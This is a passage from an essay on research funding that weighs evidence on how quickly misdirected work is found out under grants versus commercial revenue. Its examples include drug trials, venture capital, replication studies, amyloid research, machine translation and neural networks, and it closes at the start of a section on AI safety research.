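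Total funding also fell by 14%, which could have reduced the number of start-ups in another way. The effect was clearest among graduate students and young researchers, many of whom live on grants. After a cut, people in the affected group were about 30% less likely to work at a university. Some may have left before they had an idea worth commercialising. More of them joined new businesses outside high technology, a category that includes coffee shops. This explanation depends on how much money researchers had, not on who provided it.

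The 80% figure is also very uncertain. Joining a new high-tech firm is rare, so the estimate is based on a handful of people each year. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 13% to no such start-ups at all. The measure counts early employees as well as founders. The result for publications also loses statistical significance if the researchers allow for correlated outcomes among people in the same field or department. The fall in basic and highly cited publications holds up better.

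The additional patents in Babina and colleagues' study seem to have been about as good as the usual ones. The researchers describe them as lower in quality because most received few citations, but they also report that about 65% of the additional patents were little cited, compared with about 68% of all patents in the sample. The stronger finding is that the scientists studied patented more and published less, so more of their work ended up under someone's control.

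None of these outcomes measures social value, since a basic paper may lead nowhere and a patented device may save lives. But the study does show that grants supply some of the people and ideas behind new companies. Mawby and Landes want to expose founders to customers, but those founders may first need several years in which nobody expects them to sell anything.

### How public grants reach company products

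*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how NIH grants affect patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. Simply comparing grants with patents would be misleading, because both NIH and companies spend more on promising fields.

The researchers got around this by using the split between NIH's review panels and the institutes that hold the money. Two lines of research with equally good proposals can receive different amounts, depending on where each institute's budget happens to run out. The researchers compared what happened in areas that received more or less money for this reason, and linked grants to later inventions through the papers that patents cite.

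An extra $10 million in grants led to about 2.7 more company patents. This is a net increase, so the grants did more than replace research that companies would have funded anyway. Many of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. A company developing a single product would have had little reason to fund such results, and an institute that judged its grants only by progress on its own disease would have missed them.

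The study shows that money given without any expectation of sales produces knowledge that companies find worth using. This fits the theory that universities should handle the early stages of research and companies the later ones. But the study measures this by patents, which companies apply for when they expect to make money, so it can't show whether grants helped patients who are unable to pay.

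In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Azoulay, Sampat and colleagues asked which drugs had drawn on research that the NIH would not have funded with a 40% smaller budget. They used reviewers' old scores to identify the grants that would have missed out, then checked the patents on 557 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023.

Only about 7% of the drugs had a patent that came directly from NIH-funded work. But 59% had a patent citing at least one NIH-supported paper, and 51% had one citing a paper from the grants that would have gone unfunded. Companies had invented most of these drugs themselves, using published results they had not paid for. Patent ownership alone would therefore show little of NIH's contribution.

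A single citation is weak evidence that a drug depended on a paper, since a patent may cite dozens of papers and some of them hardly matter. The researchers therefore also counted drugs for which at least a quarter of the cited papers came from the grants at risk, and found 65, or about 12%. Some of these might still have been developed without the grants, because some of the scientists would have found other money and others might have made the same discoveries later. But NIH couldn't easily have protected the important projects by choosing more carefully, because reviewers' scores predict results poorly for proposals below the very top.

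## How quickly do companies find out that their research is misdirected?

Investors find it about as hard as NIH's reviewers do to tell which projects will succeed. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) compared the scores that partners at a successful venture capital firm gave start-ups when they first invested with the eventual returns. The correlation was only 0.1. If nobody can reliably choose well at the start, it matters a lot how soon people notice a bad choice.

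Mawby and Landes expect companies to notice misdirected research sooner, because customers refuse to buy. Whether they are right depends on how often people get evidence, how much they can learn from it about the problem they set out to solve, and whether anyone has to act on it. The makers of the payment fault detector, for example, may hear from customers every day, but almost entirely about false alarms and slow screens. The people who control the money can also keep paying for work they know is misdirected. People who never have to act on bad news also have little reason to look for it.

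### How fast evidence adds up

The following illustration uses invented figures. Each month a company either meets its sales target or misses it. At the start, the owner thinks the company's research is equally likely to be sound or misdirected, and will conclude that it is misdirected on reaching 95% certainty. Bayes' rule tells the owner how to update after each month:

New odds = old odds × (chance of this result if misdirected ÷ chance of this result if sound).

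Suppose the odds that research is misdirected start at 1 to 1, and that sound work meets its monthly target 80% of the time while misdirected work meets it 20% of the time. A missed target is then four times as likely if the work is misdirected, so each miss multiplies the odds of misdirection by 4, and each month on target divides them by 4. Three misses in a row would bring the odds to 64 to 1, above the 19 to 1 that corresponds to 95% certainty.

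Misdirected work sometimes meets its target by luck, which slows the process down. If sound work succeeds with probability *q* and misdirected work with probability 1 − *q*, the average number of months needed to expose misdirected work is roughly

ln 19 / [(2*q* − 1) × ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))].

This comes to about 4 months when the success rates are 80% and 20%, and about 36 months when they are 60% and 40%. The exact averages are slightly longer, at 5 and 40 months, because the odds move in whole steps. If sound and misdirected work sell equally well, the odds never change, and the owner can't learn from sales whether the research is misdirected.

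Now suppose a panel reviews the work every three years instead and reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. Starting from even odds, one negative verdict raises the odds that the research is misdirected to 9 to 1, or 90% certainty. A second raises them to 81 to 1, or about 99%, so the panel needs about two reviews.

| Evidence | Effect of one bad result on the odds | Approximate time to 95% certainty |
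|---|---:|---:|
| Monthly sales, 80% against 20% | × 4 | 4 months |
| Monthly sales, 60% against 40% | × 1.5 | 36 months |
| Monthly sales, equal rates | × 1 | Never |
| Review every three years, right 90% of the time | × 9 | 6 years |

Weak evidence can reveal misdirected research quickly if it arrives often. Monthly sales do so sooner than the review even at 60% and 40%, and they take as long as two reviews only when the figures narrow to about 57% and 43%. But more frequent sales don't help if customers would buy a broken product as readily as a working one, as they probably would with the fault detector.

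The calculation also treats each month as independent evidence. If the same customers renew out of habit, the owner may learn hardly more from twelve renewals than from one. And if the owner stops projects at 95% certainty that they are misdirected, up to one in 20 of the stopped projects will have been sound. An owner who stopped projects at a lower certainty would catch misdirected work sooner but also stop more sound projects.

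### Drug companies with only one drug

An owner can use Bayes' rule to work out that research is probably misdirected and still not stop it. Cancer drugs are useful for studying this because companies have to test them in trials, which produce much better evidence than sales figures do. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, usually on fewer than 30 patients. Phase II trials also test whether it works, and Phase III trials can involve thousands of patients. By one estimate, the average cost is about $15 million for Phase I, $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III. A company that expects a drug to fail can therefore save a lot of money by stopping early.

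Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drug candidates from publicly traded companies that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies, which had drugs on sale and many others in development, tested 139 of them. Young companies with no drug on the market, and often only one or two in development, tested the other 96.

The young companies moved 61.4% of their drug candidates into Phase II trials within two years, compared with 45.3% for the mature companies. Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in the young companies' Phase II trials and 12% in the mature companies', although this gap was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Among the candidates that had moved quickly into Phase II, the Food and Drug Administration eventually approved 8.5% of the young companies' drugs and 28.6% of the mature companies'.

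The young companies with plenty of cash, meaning at least $30 million, account for most of the difference.

| | Mature companies | Young, less cash | Young, more cash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Share moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Share of those moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Only one of the 31 drugs that cash-rich young companies took into Phase II went on to Phase III. Tumours shrank in about 4% of their patients.

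Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern by what managers stand to lose. Let *p* be the probability that Phase II succeeds, *X* the expected value of the drug if it does, *I* the cost of the trial, and *A* what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. Managers who cared only about their shareholders would continue when

*pX* − *I* ≥ *A*.

The managers of a company with one drug also gain a private benefit, *b*, from continuing. They keep their jobs, and they keep using expertise that would be worth little on another project. They therefore continue when

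*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*.

Suppose *X* is $200 million, *I* is $24 million, *A* is $6 million and *b* is $10 million. Shareholders would want the trial to go ahead only if its chance of success was at least 15%, but the managers would accept 10%. At 10%, the company would spend $24 million to gain an expected $20 million and give up the $6 million it could have had by stopping, so the shareholders would lose $10 million.

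A company with $24 million in the bank can spend it without anyone else's approval, but a company with no cash must raise the whole amount from investors, who won't provide it unless the chance of success is at least 12%. In a mature company, senior managers choose among many drugs and have no special reason to favour one, so they can drop a bad drug without losing their jobs.

*b* can also stand for honest optimism. Managers who overestimate *p* make the same decisions as managers who are protecting their salaries, and these data don't distinguish between the two.

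Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that young companies were instead taking sensible risks on drugs that would be worth more if they worked. Their results barely changed when they accounted for how new each drug's mechanism was and how large its market might be. The few young companies that launched a drug also sold less of it, averaging $108 million in the third year, compared with $204 million for mature companies.

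Reluctance to stop is probably only part of the explanation, though. If young companies had started with equally good drugs and stopped fewer of them, the share of their original candidates that reached Phase III should have been at least as large as the mature companies' share. On the study's timetable, only 8 of the young companies' 96 candidates (8%) reached Phase III, compared with 22 of the mature companies' 139 (16%). The young companies may have started with weaker drugs or had too little money for Phase III. Cash was not assigned at random, so companies that had raised a lot of it may also have differed in other ways.

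The study also can't show how many of the failed drugs came from misdirected research, since a drug can fail after a sensible trial. It does show that people can continue despite good evidence that they should stop.

This finding is about investor capital. The young companies had nothing on sale that patients and doctors could refuse, and what revenue they had came mostly from research contracts and payments from larger partners. Mature companies did have customers, but for other drugs, and Guedj and Scharfstein attribute their better decisions to having alternatives. The results therefore don't contradict Mawby and Landes's claim about sales, but they are evidence against assuming that any company will correct itself quickly. This seems particularly relevant to well-funded laboratories with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence.

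The companies with less cash still had to persuade someone before each expensive step, and they behaved almost like mature companies. This is some evidence that needing money imposes discipline. A researcher whose grant is about to run out is in much the same position as these companies.

### Paying for research in stages

Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 drug candidates owned by private companies, many of which probably had venture capital. Venture investors try to prevent excess cash by providing only a little money at a time. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed companies. Their investors gathered information periodically and kept the option to stop funding them. The investors checked more often in industries that spent heavily on research.

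Kerr and colleagues use an example to show why early tests are valuable. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose an early test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after subtracting its cost. If the result is bad, the investor abandons the project. The option to test first is therefore worth 10% of $890, or $89, and if the test costs less than that, a project that wasn't worth funding all at once becomes a good investment.

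About 55% of the US start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested in them, but they produced about half of the total return. Venture investors can therefore tolerate many mistakes, though these figures don't show how early they noticed them.

Some evidence suggests that investors are slow to recognize weak companies, or at least slow to stop funding them. In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) found that US venture investors between 1989 and 2004 became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in, even though the expected returns were falling. Guler suggests that politics inside the investment firm and pressure from fellow investors kept money going to weak companies. Funding in stages therefore gives investors regular chances to stop, but these pressures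 can still lead them to continue.

Kerr and colleagues point out that a few investors usually make these decisions, often well before the start-up has a product to sell. In this respect the investors resemble a grantmaker who awards money one year at a time, except that they lose their own and their backers' money when they are wrong.

Staging also changes which problems attract money. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that when some start-ups became much cheaper to test, investors responded by giving a little money to more of them and abandoning them more readily. Investment grew disproportionately in fields where investors could learn a start-up's prospects quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies, whose first tests cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share. Kerr and colleagues describe how venture capitalists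 invested heavily in solar power and biofuels, learned that these technologies had to be proved in large, expensive plants, and mostly withdrew.

Start-ups may find their mistakes sooner partly because investors avoid problems on which mistakes take years to show, which makes it hard to compare companies with grant recipients. If a company and a university both worked on a fault that occurs once a century, the company might find its mistakes no sooner than the university.

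### Do founders listen?

Founders can stop a project without waiting for investors to do it. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2017) studied 4,328 new ventures in 96 competitions where expert judges scored business plans. In 35 competitions, the organisers privately told losing founders their rank, while in the other 61, founders learned only that they had lost. Founders who learned that they had ranked low were more likely to give up than similar founders who weren't told their rank, with estimates of the increase ranging from 12% to 26%.

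Low marks for the market, finances, business model or team affected whether founders continued, but low marks for the product or technology did not, perhaps because founders thought they understood those better than the judges did. This makes the marks a less promising way to expose misdirected research, because the flaw usually lies in the technology. Founders who had already raised outside money also responded less to low marks.

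Founders learn more from feedback if they decide beforehand what it would mean. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* describes a trial in which 116 Italian start-ups learned to gather market feedback. A randomly chosen group also learned to make predictions about their idea and test them rigorously. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, later combined four such trials covering 759 firms and found that this extra training made founders more likely to abandon their ideas. Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trials reports that 34% of firms ended their projects during the study and that many had no revenue. Researchers on grants could learn to test their ideas in the same way, so this method of detecting misdirected research sooner doesn't depend on sales.

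### Learning from a rival's failure

Companies can also learn that their research is misdirected from a competitor's failure. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examined how companies with a drug in Phase II reacted when a competitor abandoned a project between 1997 and 2014. When the competitor's drug used the same technology, companies became 23% more likely to drop their own. When it also treated the same disease, they became more than twice as likely to do so. When it treated the same disease with a different technology, its failure made no difference on average, since it mainly meant one fewer competitor.

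Companies therefore seem to distinguish news about the science from news about the market. Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned this way, they would have run Phase II trials for 3.7% longer in total, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Companies with drugs in the final stage of trials reacted less, even though they had the most money still to lose.

The pressure to earn revenue gives companies a reason to hide their failures, and other researchers can't learn from failures that are kept secret. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that, before 2017, companies reported only 60% of unsuccessful Phase 2 trials within two years of completion, compared with 85% of successful ones. A stricter US rule then raised the share of failures reported to 75%.

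After the rule took effect, the median length of a Phase 2 trial also rose from about 700 days to about 900, apparently because companies preferred to wait for each other's results. Trials may have slowed down for other reasons too, but companies were then especially unlikely to start a trial when related trials had finished and not yet reported. Waiting helps a company avoid repeating a rival's mistake, but if every company waits, they all take longer to find out that their research is misdirected.

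Failed research can still be valuable to other people, so a company's failure doesn't always mean its research was misdirected. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to later drugs with similar molecules and found that most of the revenue from these successors traced back to candidates that had failed. In the late 1970s, for instance, the Japanese company Sankyo developed compactin, which lowered cholesterol in animals, but later gave up on it because of harmful effects. Merck developed a similar compound that in 1987 became the first approved statin, now a common type of heart drug.

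Frankel and colleagues argue that companies undervalue this kind of learning because competitors also benefit from it. In their data, companies were more reluctant to develop novel drugs in areas where competitors were more active. Drug companies also test university findings before building on them, and have failed to reproduce many of them, as discussed below.

### The expert systems boom

Most of these studies looked at companies with few or no customers, but the AI companies of the 1980s had plenty. Many of them sold *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to answer questions in a narrow field. MYCIN, an early one built at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics about as accurately as doctors. Another, XCON, worked out how to configure computers for the manufacturer DEC.

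*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) tells the history of these companies from press reports and more than twenty interviews. In the late 1970s, DARPA reduced its funding for AI because the research hadn't produced anything clearly useful to the military. Researchers turned to industry and started companies. Japan announced a national programme to build intelligent computers, and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded two of the new companies, co-wrote a popular book warning Americans about it. Large firms such as Ford, Boeing and General Motors invested in the start-ups and bought their products.

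Many customers bought a *shell*, a program that could apply rules but didn't contain any. The customer had to interview its own specialists, turn their knowledge into rules and connect the shell to the company's databases. Shells were often written in Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers but known by few company programmers. Customers also bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run that language quickly.

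As a result, Phillips writes, customers used very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s. The shells fit the definition of misdirected work fairly well. Even a perfect shell wouldn't have solved most customers' problems, because they couldn't supply what was missing. Lisp machines are a less clear case. At first they ran Lisp better than other computers, but ordinary computers caught up and cost far less.

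Companies couldn't see any of this in their sales for years. Expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985. In 1986, forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue turned out to be around $400 million. Phillips concludes that excitement kept the industry going despite its problems for its first decade, since customers bought the products for what they were supposed to do. In terms of the earlier illustration, sound and misdirected products were selling about equally well, so companies learned almost nothing from each sale.

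Symbolics sold Lisp machines for about six years before falling revenue showed that it had a problem. Founders who came mostly from MIT's AI laboratory started the company in 1980, and it released its first machine in 1981. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, puts its product revenue at $101.6 million in fiscal 1986, $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988, a drop of nearly half in two years. The company filed for bankruptcy a few years later.

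During the good years, the company's researchers felt little pressure from the need for revenue. Graylin and colleagues write that the company ran like an academic institute, with groups pursuing unrelated projects and paying little attention to cost. David Moon, one of its engineers, recalled that "a lot of software got written for its own sake". When the crisis came, the board hired a manager who cut research spending, but the founder and the research staff resisted. In January 1988 the board forced out both the manager and the founder.

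Part of the demand came from the government. DARPA had paid for many expert systems projects connected with Star Wars, the US missile defence programme, and many of them used Symbolics machines. Phillips argues that companies with close ties to the leading university laboratories won the big early government deals and later struggled to serve ordinary businesses. These companies' revenue depended partly on the public research budgets that also fund grants, and it fell when those budgets shrank.

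Venture capitalists made the problem worse by pressing companies to sell more software and do less consulting, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. But customers needed a lot of help to get a system working.

The Carnegie Group, which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded in 1983, eventually adapted. It had still not made a profit by 1989. By 1992, under a new chief executive with a background in sales, it had recorded eight profitable quarters in a row, while most of its income came from building systems for individual clients. This is the kind of correction Mawby and Landes have in mind, but it took the company more than six years, while money from corporate shareholders covered its losses.

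Software Memories' *AI memories*, written by someone who dealt with AI companies at the time, reports that the expert systems business never became very large and that its suppliers didn't prosper much. Customers did use the technology to grant credit, price airline tickets and maintain equipment. By the late 1990s, companies such as i2 and Trilogy were selling software with much of the knowledge for a particular industry already built in. Even they found that customers needed a lot of consulting, and made it part of their business models.

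## How quickly is misdirected grant-funded research found out?

Researchers on grants have no sales figures to show that their work is misdirected. Their funder's main chance to notice a mistake comes when the grant is up for renewal, and most US federal grants last three to seven years. If the renewal panel misses the mistake, it may not be found until an attempt to repeat the results fails, outsiders review the whole field, or the field's leaders die.

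The panel in the earlier illustration was right 90% of the time and needed about two reviews, one every three years, to expose misdirected research. A panel that was right only 75% of the time would need about six reviews, or 18 years. It may take even longer, because each panel reads many of the same publications as the previous one and may well repeat its mistakes.

A failed renewal can end research much sooner, but usually without revealing that it was misdirected. Suppose that, with money as tight as it was at NIH in 2025, sound proposals win funding 15% of the time and misdirected ones 11%. A rejection then raises the odds that a proposal is misdirected by only about 5% (0.89 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.05). The laboratory may have to stop, but the funder has learned almost nothing about whether the research was misdirected and could fund another laboratory with the same mistaken idea.

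### Companies that repeated the experiments

Drug companies often start from university discoveries. Turning one into a drug can cost hundreds of millions of euros, so many companies repeat the key experiments first. In 2011, scientists at the German company Bayer reported on 67 of their early projects from the previous four years. They had asked the 23 laboratory heads involved how the published results compared with the company's own. The results agreed completely in 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, discrepancies delayed the project or, more often, led Bayer to drop it. For the 47 cancer projects, the success rate was below a quarter, according to Fox News' *In cancer science, many discoveries don't hold up*.

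Copying the published procedure exactly did not solve the problem. Results from prestigious journals, or from several independent groups, were no more reliable than others. Bayer's projects took 6 to 12 months on average, sometimes with three or four people working full-time.

Amgen, an American biotechnology company, made similar checks over about ten years. Begley and Ellis reported in 2012 that its scientists had tried to confirm 53 "landmark" cancer papers and succeeded with six, or 11%. Begley had taken part in the work. When a result didn't hold up, the scientists tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' laboratory.

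Amgen chose papers that described something completely new, so 11% is probably lower than the rate for cancer research in general. It also tested findings in additional models, because a treatment that works in just one experimental set-up is unlikely to help many patients. Some of the 47 failures may therefore have been real effects that were too narrow to be useful.

An experiment that gives a false result has failed on its own terms, so it isn't misdirected in the sense defined earlier, but later research that assumes the result is true can easily be. Begley and Ellis write that some of the unconfirmed papers had led to hundreds of others that elaborated on the original finding without testing it, and that some had led to clinical trials. According to *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research*, the papers that Amgen couldn't reproduce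 drew more citations than those it could. A grant panel that relied on citations would therefore have favoured the papers that couldn't be reproduced.

Repeating an experiment doesn't catch every kind of misdirected work. A drug that acts on a mechanism found only in mice could work in mice every time.

Bayer's and Amgen's customers played no part in exposing these results. The companies checked because they were about to spend a lot of their own money on the next step, and they kept most of what they learned to themselves. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* pointed out in 2014 that neither company had released its data or methods, or said which effects it had tested and how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the companies' work. Public agencies were still paying people to build on findings without being able to tell which had failed,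 so for those agencies the failures remained undetected.

Amgen later helped to make such results public. Kamb, who worked at Amgen, and Alberts introduced a channel on the publishing platform F1000Research for attempts to confirm earlier findings, whether or not they succeeded, in *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data* (Alberts and Kamb, 2016).

### Public replication projects

The people who complained about the missing data set up their own project and planned to repeat findings from 50 high-impact cancer papers published between 2010 and 2012. In its survey of replication research, *Clinical EFT as an evidence-based practice* notes that an early attempt to replicate five cancer studies succeeded for only two. The final assessments appeared in 2021, about ten years after the original papers, and by then a laboratory could have renewed its grant two or three times.

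*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares early cancer research to a diagnostic test that picks out ideas worth trying on patients. The project's results suggest that this test passes many findings that are not reproducible. Kane and Kimmelman point out that nobody yet knows how often it rejects real effects. If it rejects many of them, patients could miss out on some good treatments if the test were made stricter.

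A failed replication can be mistaken too. When 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments published in 2008, they reproduced fewer than half. But *Hurdles in Basic Science Translation* reports that in another project, many laboratories each tested the same 13 psychology findings and together confirmed ten. The two projects tested different findings, so the contrast doesn't prove that more laboratories would have confirmed the findings that failed in the first project. It is still a reason not to end a line of research after one failed replication, even though waiting for several takes longer.

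### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, and compared 3,076 narrow fields these scientists had worked in to similar fields whose leading scientists had not died.

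After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the field, relative to the comparison fields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. NIH grants shifted similarly. Within five years, these outsiders' extra papers had made up for the lost ones. The outsiders' most influential work increased the most. Their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while their least-cited papers didn't increase. Most of the outsiders had done little or no work in the field before, and they drew on research from outside it.

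The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent person, since most of the new entry was in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's surviving collaborators could limit access to grants or journals, though this is only a correlation.

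The study is good evidence that a leading scientist's presence discourages other approaches. It doesn't show that the leaders' own research was misdirected, because the newcomers mostly added to earlier findings without overturning them. If a field did depend on a mistake, waiting for its leader to die would be a very slow way to correct it. Even the scientists in the study, who died early, died on average about 31 years after earning their degrees.

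### Thirty years of research on amyloid

People with Alzheimer's disease have deposits of the protein amyloid beta in their brains. According to the amyloid theory, this build-up drives the disease, so removing the protein should slow or prevent dementia. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, explains why so many drug companies accepted the theory. About three decades ago, scientists found mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's and implicate amyloid. Brain scans later made it possible to see whether a drug was removing the protein.

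Governments and companies have both spent heavily on Alzheimer's. Welingelichte Kringen's *Miljarden voor Alzheimer* puts the cost of trials over 25 years at more than $40 billion, although some trials tested other theories. Eli Lilly, which sells an amyloid drug, says in *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (2026) that it has been committed to Alzheimer's research for 35 years.

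A company can persist like this without being confident in the theory. If a successful drug would earn $30 billion, a $1 billion trial is worth running even with a one-in-twenty chance of success. A large market therefore attracts companies to a disease and gives them a reason to stay after repeated failures.

The latest drugs are antibodies that remove amyloid from the brain. In April 2026, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined the results of 17 trials of such antibodies, which had 20,342 participants in total. All the trials had company funding. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* concludes that after 18 months the drugs had a trivial effect on thinking and dementia severity. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people who took them, compared with 12 of every 1,000 who took a placebo.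 The reviewers recommend that future research focus on other mechanisms.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to how Cochrane had combined the trials. Twelve of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals, and three tested aducanumab, which its maker later withdrew. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that only two trials tested drugs now in use, lecanemab and donanemab. Bart De Strooper of University College London argued that averaging failed drugs with successful ones was bound to make the successful ones look weaker.

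That is a strong objection when deciding whether a patient should take lecanemab, but a test of the amyloid theory should also count the failed drugs, provided they removed the amyloid. John Hardy, also at University College London, argues in UK DRI's *UK Dementia Research Institute responds to Cochrane review* that successful therapies remove amyloid and unsuccessful ones do not. Cochrane's reviewers, by contrast, found no sign that removing amyloid led to meaningful benefits. Hardy and other prominent researchers published a longer reply in July, *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws* (2026).

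Even for the two drugs in use, the sides describe similar results very differently. BioSpace's *AAIC 2026* (2026) reports that they slowed decline by 27–29% in their trials. Robert Howard, a professor of old age psychiatry, says the benefits in individual trials were generally about 2% of the range of the tests. Both can be true. If patients on a placebo get worse by 1.6 points on an 18-point scale and treated patients get worse by 1.2, the drug has slowed the decline by 25%, but the difference is only 0.4 points, or about 2% of the scale.

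Whether this research was misdirected depends on how much patients would benefit if it fully achieved its goal of removing amyloid. The newer drugs remove amyloid, but patients' gains are small, and critics think this shows that amyloid was the wrong target. Defenders can reply that patients received the drugs too late or for too short a time. Yassine suggests a third possibility, that researchers moved too quickly from the rare inherited disease to the much more common form that begins late in life.

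Lilly's TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, a trial in people without symptoms, could help settle the matter. It was still under way in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). A negative result would be harder to blame on late treatment, but it would come more than 30 years after the first genetic discoveries.

Research on the main rival target, the protein tau, hasn't settled the argument either. Several antibodies against tau have failed. BioSpace's *CTAD 2026* (2026) reports that a different kind of tau drug, from Biogen, slowed decline by 38% over two years at its lowest dose. But this result was not statistically significant, and higher doses did not work better. Biogen is going ahead with a larger trial anyway.

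### The review that ended machine translation funding

From the mid-1950s, the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded research on translating foreign languages by computer. In October 1963 they asked for an advisory committee, later called ALPAC, which submitted its report in August 1965. The National Research Council published the report as *Language and Machines* in November 1966. The agencies had funded the work for about a decade before they received the committee's evaluation, somewhat longer than the Lisp machine company Symbolics took to learn from its sales that it was in trouble.

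The committee chose to ask whether machine translation would soon save money or meet a practical need, rather than whether the research was interesting science, because the agencies had funded it mostly for those practical reasons. A customer would have asked much the same questions, although the researchers had nothing to sell.

*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reports that the committee found no shortage of human translators. A government translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. The Air Force's computer system took 109 days to return documents, compared with at least 65 for outside contractors. Readers needed about twice as long to read raw computer output as a good human translation. Counting the value of readers' time, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

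Some of the evidence was less negative. In one test, eight translators found correcting a computer's translation harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw little difference. The main report quoted one of the dissatisfied translators at length. It also compared samples from general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with the output of a 1954 demonstration that could handle only a few carefully chosen sentences. The older samples naturally read better. Hutchins still agrees that the translation quality was poor and that the results did not appear to justify the expense.

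Hutchins thinks the committee was wrong to consider only the US government's needs, looking at translation from Russian and ignoring the growing needs of international business. The committee did not want to end all research on language and computers. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres.

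People mostly remembered the report as saying that machine translation was hopeless. Hutchins writes that it ended substantial US funding for about 20 years. A project at the University of Texas did continue until 1975. Others had already lost patience before the committee did, and projects at three universities ended between 1962 and 1964. The field revived in the 1980s with new approaches, according to Hutchins's *Machine Translation*, and computers now translate text for huge numbers of people.

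ALPAC was right that the methods of 1966 would not soon produce useful machine translations, so continuing to fund them as a practical project would probably have been wasteful. But machine translation was still a problem worth solving, and cutting funding for the whole field drove away people who might have tried other methods.

### Neural networks on small grants

The best translation systems today are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. For much of their history, most AI researchers, funders and companies thought this approach was unpromising. One exception was Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun developed networks that read handwritten numbers.

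CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, was one of the funders that kept supporting the field. Geoffrey Hinton moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 it approved a programme on neural computation that Hinton had proposed with Yoshua Bengio and others (CIFAR, 2024), and the programme brought the two together with LeCun. In 2012, a network built by Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to invest heavily. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for this line of work (Farrow, 2019, *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*).

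A strict reviewer in 2000 would have had good grounds to stop research on neural networks. Hinton had written that "sooner or later" this work would converge on the methods that evolution had discovered, but no funder could check that prediction at the next renewal. A funder could also learn little from each disappointing year, because poor results were to be expected whether the idea was wrong or the computers were still too slow and the datasets too small.

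Stopping misdirected work quickly also stops some sound work that needs more time. Suppose a funder supports 20 unpopular lines of research at €1 million a year each. One of them will succeed after 25 years, but until then it looks just like the others. Stopping all 20 after ten years saves €300 million but loses the one that would have worked. Ignoring interest, continuing all 20 is worthwhile only if the success is worth more than €300 million. If each line can continue on a fifth of the money, the threshold falls to €60 million.

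Neural network research could survive this way because a few people with ordinary computers could make progress. Large drug trials can't be scaled down so easily. CIFAR's account is also a funder's history of its own greatest success, and people seldom write such histories about unpopular ideas that patient funders supported for decades and that turned out to be wrong. The example shows how much a funder can lose by giving up too soon, but not how often that happens.

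## Would revenue point AI safety research at the right problems?

AI safety research includes *alignment* (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, tools that monitor systems in use, and *interpretability* (the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer).

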